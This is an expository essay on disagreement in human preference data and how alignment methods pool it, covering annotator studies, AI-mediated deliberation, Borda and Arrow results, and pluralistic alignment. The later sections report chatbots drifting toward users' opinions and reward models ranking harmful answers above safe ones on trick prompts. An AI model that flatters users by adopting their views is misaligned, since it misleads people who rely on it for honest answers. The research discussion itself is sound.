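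A community's preferences can also stay stable while its members change. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024) compared highly upvoted content from 80 subreddits in 2016 and 2022, and found that most communities rewarded similar kinds of values in both years. Many users must have come and gone between those years, so the pattern probably persisted because of something besides individual tastes, such as rules, habits or the choice of topic. Some of the lasting values were shared across communities, such as humour, which all 80 subreddits rewarded in 2016 and all but r/legaladvice rewarded in 2022.

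Members of a community can have different tastes and still share a standard if that standard consists of the community's rules and aims, as the more plausible version of relativism holds. A reader of r/AskHistorians may enjoy unsourced jokes but agree that they don't belong there. Disagreement about the rules themselves would count against this kind of relativism, and Weld and colleagues found some. Moderators thought their communities should be 56.7 per cent less democratic than other members did. So the people who write a subreddit's rules and the people who vote under them disagree about who should set its standard.

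## Whether disagreement would survive clearer questions, better information and discussion

People in two forums can read the same words as different questions. On r/AskHistorians, moderators remove any answer that is not "in-depth and comprehensive" and ask members to upvote well-sourced ones. Sarah Gilbert, who studied the forum, describes its purpose as giving academic-level answers. According to the American Historical Association, members who want recognition as specialists must first answer three questions, which moderators judge by depth, sources and context. On r/History, moderators invite discussion, such as sharing an article, recommending a book or debating a favourite historical figure. Members may therefore read a question about the fall of Rome as a request for a thorough, sourced answer on r/AskHistorians and as the start of a conversation on r/History, and each forum may reward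 the right answer to the question as its members understand it.

Researchers could test this explanation by writing the purpose into the question. Suppose Ana and Ben both choose the long answer for a reader who wants an account she can check, and the lively paragraph for a reader who wants something to talk about. Then they had assumed different purposes because the question didn't give one, and they never disagreed about the answers themselves.

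Even a question with a factual answer can be read in two ways. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year in which Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Someone who answers "1957" can agree on all of this history with someone who answers "1963".

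Other disagreements remain after the question is clear. Two joke forums may share the purpose of making people laugh and still rank the same jokes in opposite orders. Sometimes people disagree about the purpose itself. A member of r/AskHistorians may think that casual answers mislead people wherever they appear, while a member of r/History may think that demanding sources keeps ordinary readers out.

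Immigration is harder still. A person who asks "Should the country admit more people?" usually wants to know what the country should do, and would not accept a question about what it should do by liberal standards, or by conservative standards, as what she meant. Members of r/askliberal and r/Conservative might agree on the answers to both of those questions and still disagree about hers. A clarification removes a disagreement only if the person asking could accept it as a fuller statement of her own question. Otherwise, any disagreement could be removed by adding "by the standards of people who prefer A" to the question.

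### Why annotators disagree about chatbot answers

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined how often unclear questions cause disagreement between individuals. It used about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers from MultiPref, which combines experts' and non-experts' judgments, and about 12,000 from HelpSteer2, in which three to five people scored each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5.

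Zhang and colleagues counted a pair of answers as divergent if annotators preferred different ones and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted them by the likely causes of disagreement.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
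| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal: what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal: one answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal: both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

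The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because a disagreement can have several causes. They are rough estimates, since the researchers developed the categories on 100 pairs from each dataset and checked their agreement with one another on 50 more.

A task is unclear when the two answers interpret it differently. For example, one prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a type of database). One answer described the server in the first person, and the other imitated its command line. A more detailed prompt would have settled which the user wanted. More detailed prompts would probably also have settled many disagreements about technical level, such as how much physics to include when explaining Schrödinger's cat to a beginner.

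Disagreement about length is less straightforward. Annotators disagreed over two answers to a user who asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one 356 words long and the other 53. The user could have asked for a short answer but hadn't, so the annotators had to judge on the user's behalf without that information. Each may have chosen the answer they would have liked to receive, in which case their choices reflected different preferences and did not contradict each other.

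Clarifying the prompt would help less with the remaining matters of taste and with refusals. One prompt asked for a refried bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", and people who understood it could still prefer different verses. Hume called this kind of difference innocent. Another user asked about acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. One answer listed some, and the other rejected the idea. The annotators may have disagreed about how people should treat animals, and rewording the prompt would not resolve that.

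Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from annotators' individual tastes, not their mistakes. Their evidence is indirect, because reading two answers shows how they differ but not which difference decided an annotator's choice. The last row of the table also leaves more room for mistakes than their conclusion suggests. If only one annotator notices a false statement in an answer, the other has missed something that bears on the choice, and defenders of a single standard would expect this kind of disagreement.

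A chatbot can also respond to an unclear prompt by asking what the user means. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model grade responses to unclear prompts, it gave an average of 6.94 out of 10 to those that asked for clarification and 8.48 to those that covered several interpretations. Developers who rely on such grades would discourage chatbots from asking the questions that could show whether people really disagree.

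### Written reasons and shared scales

Asking annotators for their reasons avoids some of this guesswork. In *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators answered a set of questions about toxic online comments and then reviewed their disagreements. At first, they all gave the same answer for 34 to 82 per cent of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected their errors and counted answers that could both be right as agreement, the figure rose to at least 72 per cent for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different interpretations of a comment, and the annotators generally accepted that the other interpretation was reasonable. They might still not call such a disagreement faultless, since there may be a fact about what the commenter meant.

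Chua and colleagues let people accept more than one answer. They showed 20 people in Malaysia prompts about local issues, with three chatbot responses to each. Three people judged each response as acceptable or not and wrote a short reason. For 85 of the 107 prompts, or 79 per cent, at least two of the three responses were acceptable to a majority. Chua and colleagues infer that a dataset with one winner per prompt discards answers that are valid from some cultural or historical point of view.

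The 79 per cent figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65 per cent. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, the chance of a majority accepting any one response would be

3 × 0.65² × 0.35 + 0.65³ ≈ 0.72

and the chance of at least two of the three responses passing would be

3 × 0.72² × 0.28 + 0.72³ ≈ 0.81

Random acceptance would therefore produce about the same result. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of distinct points of view than the percentage is. The study does show that people often find several answers acceptable. Two people who must each pick one answer can therefore appear to disagree even if both would have accepted either.

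A common scale does not remove disagreement either. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Everyone saw the same two examples, a question about the weather in Seattle for 0 and a request for help with child trafficking for 100. Participants still disagreed, especially about requests in the middle and upper-middle of the range. The team deliberately chose many borderline requests, so the study does not show how common such disagreement is.

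Features of the requests explained 27 per cent of the variance in ratings. The participants' backgrounds and psychological traits explained 2 per cent, or 7 per cent when the model included combinations of traits. Some of the remaining variance may come from missing information, since the harm in answering a request depends on who is asking and why. But the instructions told participants to rate each request by their own values, so only the ends of the scale had a shared meaning. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends fixing disagreements that come from unclear instructions and recording those that come from people's beliefs and experience. The harm ratings suggest that a single task can produce both kinds of disagreement.

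### How much of a field's taste people can put into words

If people could state all the criteria behind their preferences, they could at least check whether they were applying the same ones. Spangher and colleagues measured how far such criteria can be stated, using their collection of judgments from seven fields. The judgments form 42 prediction tasks, such as predicting which stories readers upvote, which papers win prizes and which code changes a project accepts.

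For each task, they compared three models. The first uses only checks that a program can run, such as how many failing software tests a code change fixes. The second also uses a language model's scores for each text on written criteria, such as whether the author explains what changed and why. The third reads the text itself along with the scores, so it can learn patterns that nobody has put into words.

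The researchers scored each model by how reliably it ranks rewarded texts above the others, with 0.5 for guessing. The share of predictable preference that stated criteria capture is then

(second model's score − 0.5) / (third model's score − 0.5)

For upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, the second model scored 0.665 and the third 0.792. The share is 0.165 / 0.292, or about 57 per cent.

This figure would be too low if the researchers had missed important criteria. They used four automated methods to propose criteria and stopped when new ones added almost nothing. Increasing the number of criteria for r/WritingPrompts from 8 to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimate that adding more would never raise it above 0.668. But no expert wrote criteria for the study, and a good fiction editor might have found some that the automated methods missed.

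The third model can also score too well by picking up irrelevant patterns, such as the popularity of a genre. Spangher and colleagues estimate that removing all such patterns would lower its score on r/WritingPrompts to about 0.73. Stated criteria would then capture about 72 per cent of the predictable preference. The percentages are therefore better for comparing fields than for measuring exactly how much of their preferences people can express.

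Stated criteria captured at least 85 per cent of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61 and 85 per cent in humour, fiction and academic peer review. Within mathematics and code, some individual tasks fell short by more than a quarter. Preferences in humour were easier to put into words than the researchers expected. On r/Jokes, stated criteria captured about 85 per cent, and one of the best criteria was whether a joke misdirects the reader before a reveal. But computer programs could check relatively little of what those criteria captured.

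Even in mathematics, where questions have right answers, people judge answers on more than correctness. On a mathematics question site, automated checks of correctness barely predicted which answer the questioner would accept, scoring 0.55 or less, while written criteria such as brevity and clear reasoning scored about 0.65. The checks may have missed many errors, or most of the answers may have been correct, leaving questioners to choose between them on other grounds.

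These percentages don't measure whether a field is right to reward what it rewards. Another strong criterion on r/Jokes was how likely people were to share a joke, which helps predict votes but is a poor reason for finding a joke funny. If editors favoured authors from famous universities, a researcher could state that criterion exactly and predict their decisions well, but it would still be a bias. A taste also need not be arbitrary just because people cannot explain it. Fluent speakers, for example, recognise an ungrammatical sentence without knowing the rule it breaks.

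A single field can also have more than one standard. Spangher and colleagues found only a moderate correlation, 0.47, between how well criteria predict a paper's citations and how well they predict its prizes. Scholars who award prizes and scholars who cite papers evidently value somewhat different things. A model can learn to predict both citations and prizes without showing which group is right.

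Clear criteria do not guarantee agreement even on practical matters. Spangher and colleagues cite research by Daniel Ho in which food-safety inspectors applying the same written code to identical conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time. More rules did not help, but having inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement.

### What happens when people discuss

In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issue in small groups, questions experts and takes the survey again. Any of these steps could change people's answers. Research on citizens' juries, which have a similar format, suggests that discussion may not matter most. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2003 study by Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer in which jurors' attitudes shifted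 more while they gathered information and reflected than during formal discussion.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a more controlled procedure with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In small groups, usually of five, each member wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A system of language models called the Habermas Machine drafted several statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them, and used a simulated election to choose which ones to show. The members ranked the chosen statements and criticised the favourite, and the system then wrote revised versions for them to rank.

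The researchers also asked people for their own positions before and after. They measured agreement within a group as the percentage on one side minus the percentage on the other. A three-to-two split scores 20, a four-to-one split scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100.

Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. It rises by 40 points when one person in a group of five moves from the minority to the majority, so the average effect equals one such switch in every five discussions. In the first of three main experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

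In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without seeing any group statements, and agreement did not change. Reading other people's views was therefore not enough to increase agreement, but the experiment did not test ordinary discussion because participants could not reply to one another. The effect does not seem to depend on AI. In another experiment, participants compared statements from a human mediator and the machine. They preferred the machine's statements 56 per cent of the time, but opinions converged to a similar degree when the human's statement won.

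Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people representative of the British population. In three weekly sessions, separate groups discussed the same nine questions. Agreement within groups rose again, and on some questions opinion moved in the same direction across groups. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, and support for reducing the number of people in prison from 60 to 75 per cent. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

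Li and colleagues later studied live discussion, although their experiment was not a replication. They placed 1,173 Americans in groups of three to discuss one of three policies by text. Beforehand, participants spent seven minutes talking to a chatbot that asked neutral questions about their views, writing answers to similar questions alone, or watching an irrelevant video. The chatbot groups scored higher on a measure of how well people justified their claims and how respectfully they treated opposing arguments. Chatbot users changed their opinions after the chatbot session, before meeting their group, while participants in the other two conditions changed theirs after the discussion.

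### Information, pressure or compromise

People may converge because they learn something. Li and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Philip Fernbach and others, who asked people to explain step by step how a policy would work. The exercise exposed gaps in their understanding and moderated extreme views, but listing reasons for a position did not. The Habermas Machine offers less opportunity to learn, because it does not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues provided no expert testimony.

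People may also change their views to match the majority. When a group began divided, the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions and the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. If everyone had been equally likely to change sides, majorities would have tended to shrink, because they had more members to lose. The participants wrote in private and never met, which should have reduced social pressure, but the group statements still gave them some idea of the others' views. Majorities could also have grown because they had the better arguments. This would usually be the case if most people are more likely than not to be right, as Condorcet's theorem assumes.

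Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raise a different concern in a reply to the study. Participants may have trusted the machine because they thought it more objective than it was, according to MINT Lab's summary in *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*. If so, they were deferring to the mediator instead of to the majority.

Finally, people may accept a compromise without changing their minds. Participants reported no change of view in 60.3 per cent of cases, yet in 66.6 per cent they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of their current view. So in at least a quarter of cases, people reported no change of view but still preferred the group's wording. The machine may have expressed their opinions better than they had, or it may have found wording that both sides could accept. *Towards Automating Deliberation*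 criticises the machine's design for placing too much weight on agreement.

Compromise over wording cannot explain the whole effect, because people also changed their ratings of a separate statement that the machine had not written. But better conversation does not always change people's views. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes an experiment by Lisa Argyle and colleagues in which an AI system suggested more polite and understanding ways to phrase messages about politics. People rated the conversations more highly, but their policy positions did not systematically shift.

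Even if people converged only because they were better informed, that would not refute subjectivism, since people with similar values should agree more once they share the facts. Groups that never met changed their views on asylum in the same direction, which is hard to attribute to pressure within any one group. But a subjectivist can say that the participants already shared some sympathy for refugees and found new reasons to act on it, while a defender of a single standard can say that they came closer to the right answer.

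Disagreement that remains after discussion doesn't settle whether there is a single correct answer either. Participants' opinions on Brexit may have stayed the same because they had different values, or because they had made errors that three one-hour sessions were unlikely to correct.

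## Whether one target can be built from conflicting preferences

Developers often train a single model for people who disagree, so they need a rule for turning conflicting preferences into one target. The usual rule is pooling, which treats all the preferences as if they came from one person.

Suppose that 1,000 people choose between answers A and B. Of these, 600 belong to a community in which 80 per cent prefer A, and 400 belong to one in which 90 per cent prefer B. A gets 480 votes from the pro-A community and 40 from the pro-B community, or 52 per cent of the total. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the fitted gap between the scores is the logarithm of the odds:

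s(A) − s(B) = ln(0.52 / 0.48) = 0.08

If the two communities were fitted separately, the gap would be 1.39 for the pro-A community and −2.20 for the pro-B community. Pooling their strong, opposite preferences produces a single weak one.

With 500 voters from each community, A gets 45 per cent of the vote and B wins. A wins only if the pro-A community supplies more than 57 per cent of the voters, so the winner can change without anyone changing their mind. If the pooled winner were the correct answer, a developer could change the correct answer by recruiting annotators from a different forum.

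The method of averaging also affects which option wins. With the original 600 and 400 voters, the average of the two separate score gaps is 0.6 × 1.39 − 0.4 × 2.20, or about −0.05, so B wins.

Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians. Nationally, 49 per cent supported privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples) and 48 per cent favoured equal treatment across race and religion. But 73 per cent of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65 per cent of respondents from East Malaysia favoured equal treatment. These two groups had opposite majority views, which someone seeing only the national figures could mistake for indecision.

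### What a pooled reward model computes

With two answers, pooling amounts to a majority vote. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that with more than two, the reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count when there is "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a choice but that the model doesn't see, such as who is judging. An answer's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other answers.

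Training produces this ranking because it adjusts each answer's score until the answer's predicted average win rate matches its actual one, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. A higher score means a higher predicted average, so the scores rank answers in the order of their actual average win rates. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the model can give any answer any score.

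Now suppose there are three answers. All 600 members of one community rank them A, B, C, and all 400 members of the other rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B ranks first, although 60 per cent of people prefer A to both B and C. If the developer leaves C out of the dataset, A ranks first. The order of A and B therefore depends on whether the dataset includes C, which nobody prefers to B.

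The 600 can also make A win by lying. If they claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40 per cent, below A's 60. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to lie like this whenever developers pool their choices. People have long made the same complaint about the Borda count, and Borda reportedly replied that he had intended his scheme for honest people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

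Pooling also ignores how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and asks them whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose that 80 per cent of the students have high incomes and would rather read something else. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that showing the information makes each high-income student 1 unit worse off by wasting their time, and each low-income student 50 units better off. The average gain is 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 units, but the students would vote against showing it by 80 to 20.

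Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much. They add that giving more weight to people with extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

Real reward models are also limited in the scores they can assign to different answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 theorem by Ge and colleagues about models that score each answer by a weighted sum of its features. With the standard training method, such a model can rank answer B above answer A even when every voter prefers A to B.

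Researchers have since found ways around some of these results. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Xiao and colleagues showed in 2025 that training does follow pairwise majorities if a single person judges each comparison. Hollender and Kraiczy showed in 2026 that giving some comparisons more weight can make the model follow both majority and unanimous preferences. Developers still have to choose a voting rule, but they have more than one option.

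### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Respecting majorities brings its own problem. Suppose that three communities of equal size rank three answers as follows:

- ABC
- BCA
- CAB

Two of the three communities prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though each community's own ranking is consistent. Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem, also discovered that majority preferences can form such cycles.

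A developer who holds two votes in succession can get any result by choosing which answer enters last, because that answer wins. For example, if A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C, but if B faces C first, B wins and then loses to A.

A pooled reward model does not capture the cycle. Each answer beats one rival by two to one and loses to the other by the same margin, so all three win half their comparisons on average and get equal scores. The model therefore predicts an even split for every pair, when the actual split is two to one.

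In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that take each person's ranking and produce a collective one, and asked whether any rule could meet five conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
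- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers A to B, the result ranks A above B.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no single person whose strict preferences always prevail.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective order of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.

With three or more alternatives, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the social ordering condition, as it did with the three communities. The Borda count fails independence because C affected the order of A and B. In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson and Prokopenko (2025) proved a stronger version, in which a rule that meets the other conditions can produce a cycle through every alternative, leaving no ranking at all.

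Arrow's theorem concerns only rules for combining rankings. It holds whether or not there is a correct ranking, so it can't be evidence that no answer is better than another. For example, if three doctors' rankings of three treatments form a cycle, majority voting cannot combine them into one ranking, but one treatment may still cure the most patients. The theorem also doesn't apply to the choice between two answers about immigration, because majority voting meets all five conditions when there are only two alternatives.

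It is also unclear whether the theorem limits a single person weighing several values, such as honesty and kindness. The encyclopedia describes Susan Hurley's argument that it does not. She argues that a method for weighing values doesn't have to handle every conceivable combination of rankings, because a moral value can rank the same options in only one way, whereas a voter might have ranked them differently.

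Arrow's conditions can also be disputed, and dropping one can make a collective ranking possible. Suppose three answers are 50, 300 and 2,000 words long. Everyone has a favourite length and likes the others less the further they are from it. If the number of voters is odd, majority voting then always produces a ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. The encyclopedia cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to this pattern.

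Another option is to collect grades instead of rankings. If people grade each answer as good, acceptable or poor, a rule that ranks answers by their median grade can meet versions of all five conditions. This works only if people mean the same thing by each grade. Users of r/History may call an answer "good" that users of r/AskHistorians would call "acceptable".

Adding up the strengths of people's preferences requires even more. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If everyone's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the system that serves them satisfies the axioms too and respects unanimous preferences, then the system must maximise a weighted sum:

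U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Here Uᵢ measures how much person i values an outcome, and wᵢ is that person's weight. The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal. But equal weights mean little unless one person's units are comparable with another's, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that they are.

Voting theory fits language models imperfectly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Dai and Fleisig's observation that elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write a vast number of answers and changes as it learns. This makes it impossible to rank every answer, but it also means a third answer may suit people who disagree about the first two.

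### The same votes under other rules

Developers can give everyone the pooled winner or use another rule. The table shows how often members of the original two communities, with 600 and 400 voters, would get the answer they prefer under different rules.

| Rule | Pro-A community | Pro-B community | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling: A for everyone | 80% | 10% | 52% |
| Conditioning: A for one community, B for the other | 80% | 90% | 84% |
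| Matching the pooled votes: A 52% of the time | 51% | 48% | 50% |
| Protecting the worse-off community with one answer: B for everyone | 20% | 90% | 48% |
| Protecting the worse-off community with a random choice: A half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |

**Conditioning on the community** satisfies the most people, and ComPO does this with subreddit names. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls a model "steerable" if it can faithfully adopt a perspective that someone specifies.

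Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, do this without votes. Their method looks up a community's past conversations on similar subjects and favours new responses that resemble the ones members accepted. Human annotators, experts and language models preferred these responses to those of models trained by imitation or only given instructions. Gerard and Volkova stress that acceptance is not endorsement, because moderation and unequal power also affect what remains on a forum. One of their tests used support forums for people with eating disorders, where learning whatever members accept could do harm.

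A relativist would say that an answer conditioned on a community is right for that community, while a subjectivist would say only that its members like the answer. Someone who believes in a single standard can also approve of the answer if the two communities differ in what their members already know. Conditioning can therefore succeed whichever view is true.

**Learning a distribution** can mean two things. Siththaranjan and colleagues give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, each answer has a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, and

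P(A beats B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is 1 higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, A should win 92 per cent of the time. If both are 2, A should win only 64 per cent of the time, because the judges' opinions vary more.

The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The responses explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77 per cent for harmlessness, but only 53 per cent when the researchers mixed the two kinds of comparison. The lower figure revealed the conflict even though the model had no information about which criterion each comparison used.

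This helped with safety. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful response above a safe one 25.1 per cent of the time. When the researchers judged each response by the bottom of its range of scores, the figure fell to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent.

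However, researchers can't tell who disagrees from a wide range of scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that researchers cannot identify hidden types of annotator from choices between two responses. They would need people to rank at least three.

The other kind of distribution is over a model's answers. Sorensen and colleagues call a model "distributionally pluralistic" if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. Such a model is useful for trying out survey questions, but its answers need not be correct. If 30 per cent of the population believes a false immigration figure, the model should state that figure 30 per cent of the time.

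A model that matches the population as a whole may also misrepresent every group in it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example in which 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of an equally large group prefer A. A model that swapped the two groups' preferences would still match the overall 50–50 split.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) mentions MaxMin-RLHF, a method that aims to protect the worst-off group, as an alternative to maximising the average. The method rests on a moral claim about fairness and doesn't require a view about which answer is correct. The result depends heavily on how the developer draws the groups. If ten people who insist on a false figure count as a group, they may be the worst off and decide the answer for everyone.

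Giving some people more influence can also help find the truth. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers might ask the people most affected by a potential harm to judge it, partly because those people are likely to know more about it. This reason holds only if judgments of harm can be right or wrong.

Some researchers would let the model choose at random in the three-way cycle. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) links a training method called Nash learning to "maximal lotteries", a voting rule from 1984. This rule would give each answer in the cycle a one-third chance. But when there are only two answers, it always picks the one with more votes, so it doesn't protect minorities.

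**Seeking an answer that opposed groups accept** requires asking people which answers they find acceptable, as well as which they prefer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 85 per cent of the pro-A community and 30 per cent of the pro-B community find A acceptable, while 30 per cent of the pro-A community and 95 per cent of the pro-B community find B acceptable. A new answer, C, might be acceptable to 70 per cent of the pro-A community and 75 per cent of the pro-B community, even if it is hardly anyone's favourite.

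Looking only for favourites can miss responses that a majority finds acceptable. In the Malaysian study, which compared three responses to each of 107 prompts, the response labelled C was the single winner for only 14 prompts, but a majority found it acceptable for 73.

If opposed groups tend to make different mistakes and both accept an answer, that is some evidence that the answer is correct. The evidence is weaker if the answer is vague. For example, "Immigration has costs and benefits" might satisfy both r/askliberal and r/Conservative because it gives neither group any information.

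**Presenting several reasonable answers** avoids choosing between them. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. They count an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if an overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it, and as merely reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population would agree".

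Both definitions use agreement in place of evidence. A false belief would count as reasonable if enough people held it, and as correct if nearly everybody did. Sorensen and colleagues recognise the danger of false balance and suggest that a model could state how much support each answer has. The model would have to distinguish the evidence for an answer from its popularity, because many people may believe a vaccine myth that has no evidence behind it.

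*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to present several views, whereas an earlier system combined a general model with separate models for different communities. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, a benchmark that scores such models by extracting opinions from real discussions, grouping similar ones and checking which groups a response covers.

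Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring both coverage, the share of people's views that a model presents, and validity, the share of the views it presents that people hold. If people hold four views and a model presents five, of which three match, its coverage is 75 per cent and its validity 60 per cent. A view counts as valid if people hold it, whether or not it is true. Only four of the 29 works that met their survey's criteria tested this kind of coverage, and all four used a general population, not particular countries or groups.

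### Echo chambers and factual errors

A model that gives each community what it likes could leave everyone hearing only agreement. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that this can happen even if the model's answers as a whole reflect the full range of opinion. If it agrees with a liberal in one conversation and a conservative in the next, its answers include both views, but neither person encounters a view different from their own.

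One proposal is to keep disagreement visible within each conversation. The model would acknowledge that a view is one among several, point out conflicts with other reasonable views, and change its position only when given a reason, not because the user insists. In a small test on disputed questions of value, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed, both tended to drift towards the user's opinion and scored poorly on giving principled reasons for the change.

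The objection is stronger for politics than for taste. Little is lost when a chatbot tells puns to someone who likes them or gives short recipes to a cook who wants them, but a person who asks whether immigration lowers wages may lose a great deal by hearing only the answer that r/Conservative or r/askliberal would upvote.

Defenders of conditioning can reply that a model may learn what a community prefers without tailoring its answers to that preference for every member. The same model could write the answer each forum would upvote and show the two side by side, with labels. To do this, it must have learned each community's preferences separately, because pooling them loses that information. But a company that rewards its model for pleasing each user has little reason to have it show both answers.

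Conditioning a model on community can also treat a factual error as a matter of taste. If r/Conservative upvotes one false figure and r/askliberal another, the model learns to give each community its own false figure. Pooling the votes does not fix this, because the model then gives everyone whichever false figure has more votes. Developers could check facts by a common standard and let only tone, length and emphasis vary between communities. Relativists such as Lasersohn should not object to this, since he held that whether chili contains pork does not depend on the judge.

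The hard part of that proposal is deciding what to emphasize. Two answers can contain only true statements and still leave opposite impressions of immigration if one describes the taxes that immigrants pay and the other describes the pressure on housing. Someone has to decide which omissions are misleading, and members of the two forums may disagree about that too.

### Norms in place of preferences

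Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target altogether. In their view, an AI system should follow the norms for its role, and everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate those norms. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, not the average driver's preferences about speeding.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this without saying so. Annotators usually judge which answer better meets a criterion such as helpfulness or harmlessness, rather than which they would enjoy most, so their choices are evidence about how to apply the criterion. Even if most users said they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, that wouldn't settle whether it should write them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto.

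One proposal is to model a general assistant on a good human assistant. When a choice is hard, a good assistant helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It respects the person's values and refuses to harm others.

Agreeing on such a role for a chatbot might help with immigration, because it requires much less than agreeing about immigration itself. Members of r/askliberal and r/Conservative who cannot agree on an answer might still agree that a chatbot should report the evidence accurately, describe each side in terms its supporters would accept, and leave the decision to the reader.

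One difficulty is that people disagree about norms too, as Reddit's moderators and members do about how democratic their communities should be. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system can follow the norms people *would* agree on if they negotiated, and that each group can have its own system where that system hardly affects anyone else. They also argue that agreement on a few principles should be easier to reach than agreement on how to rank every outcome.

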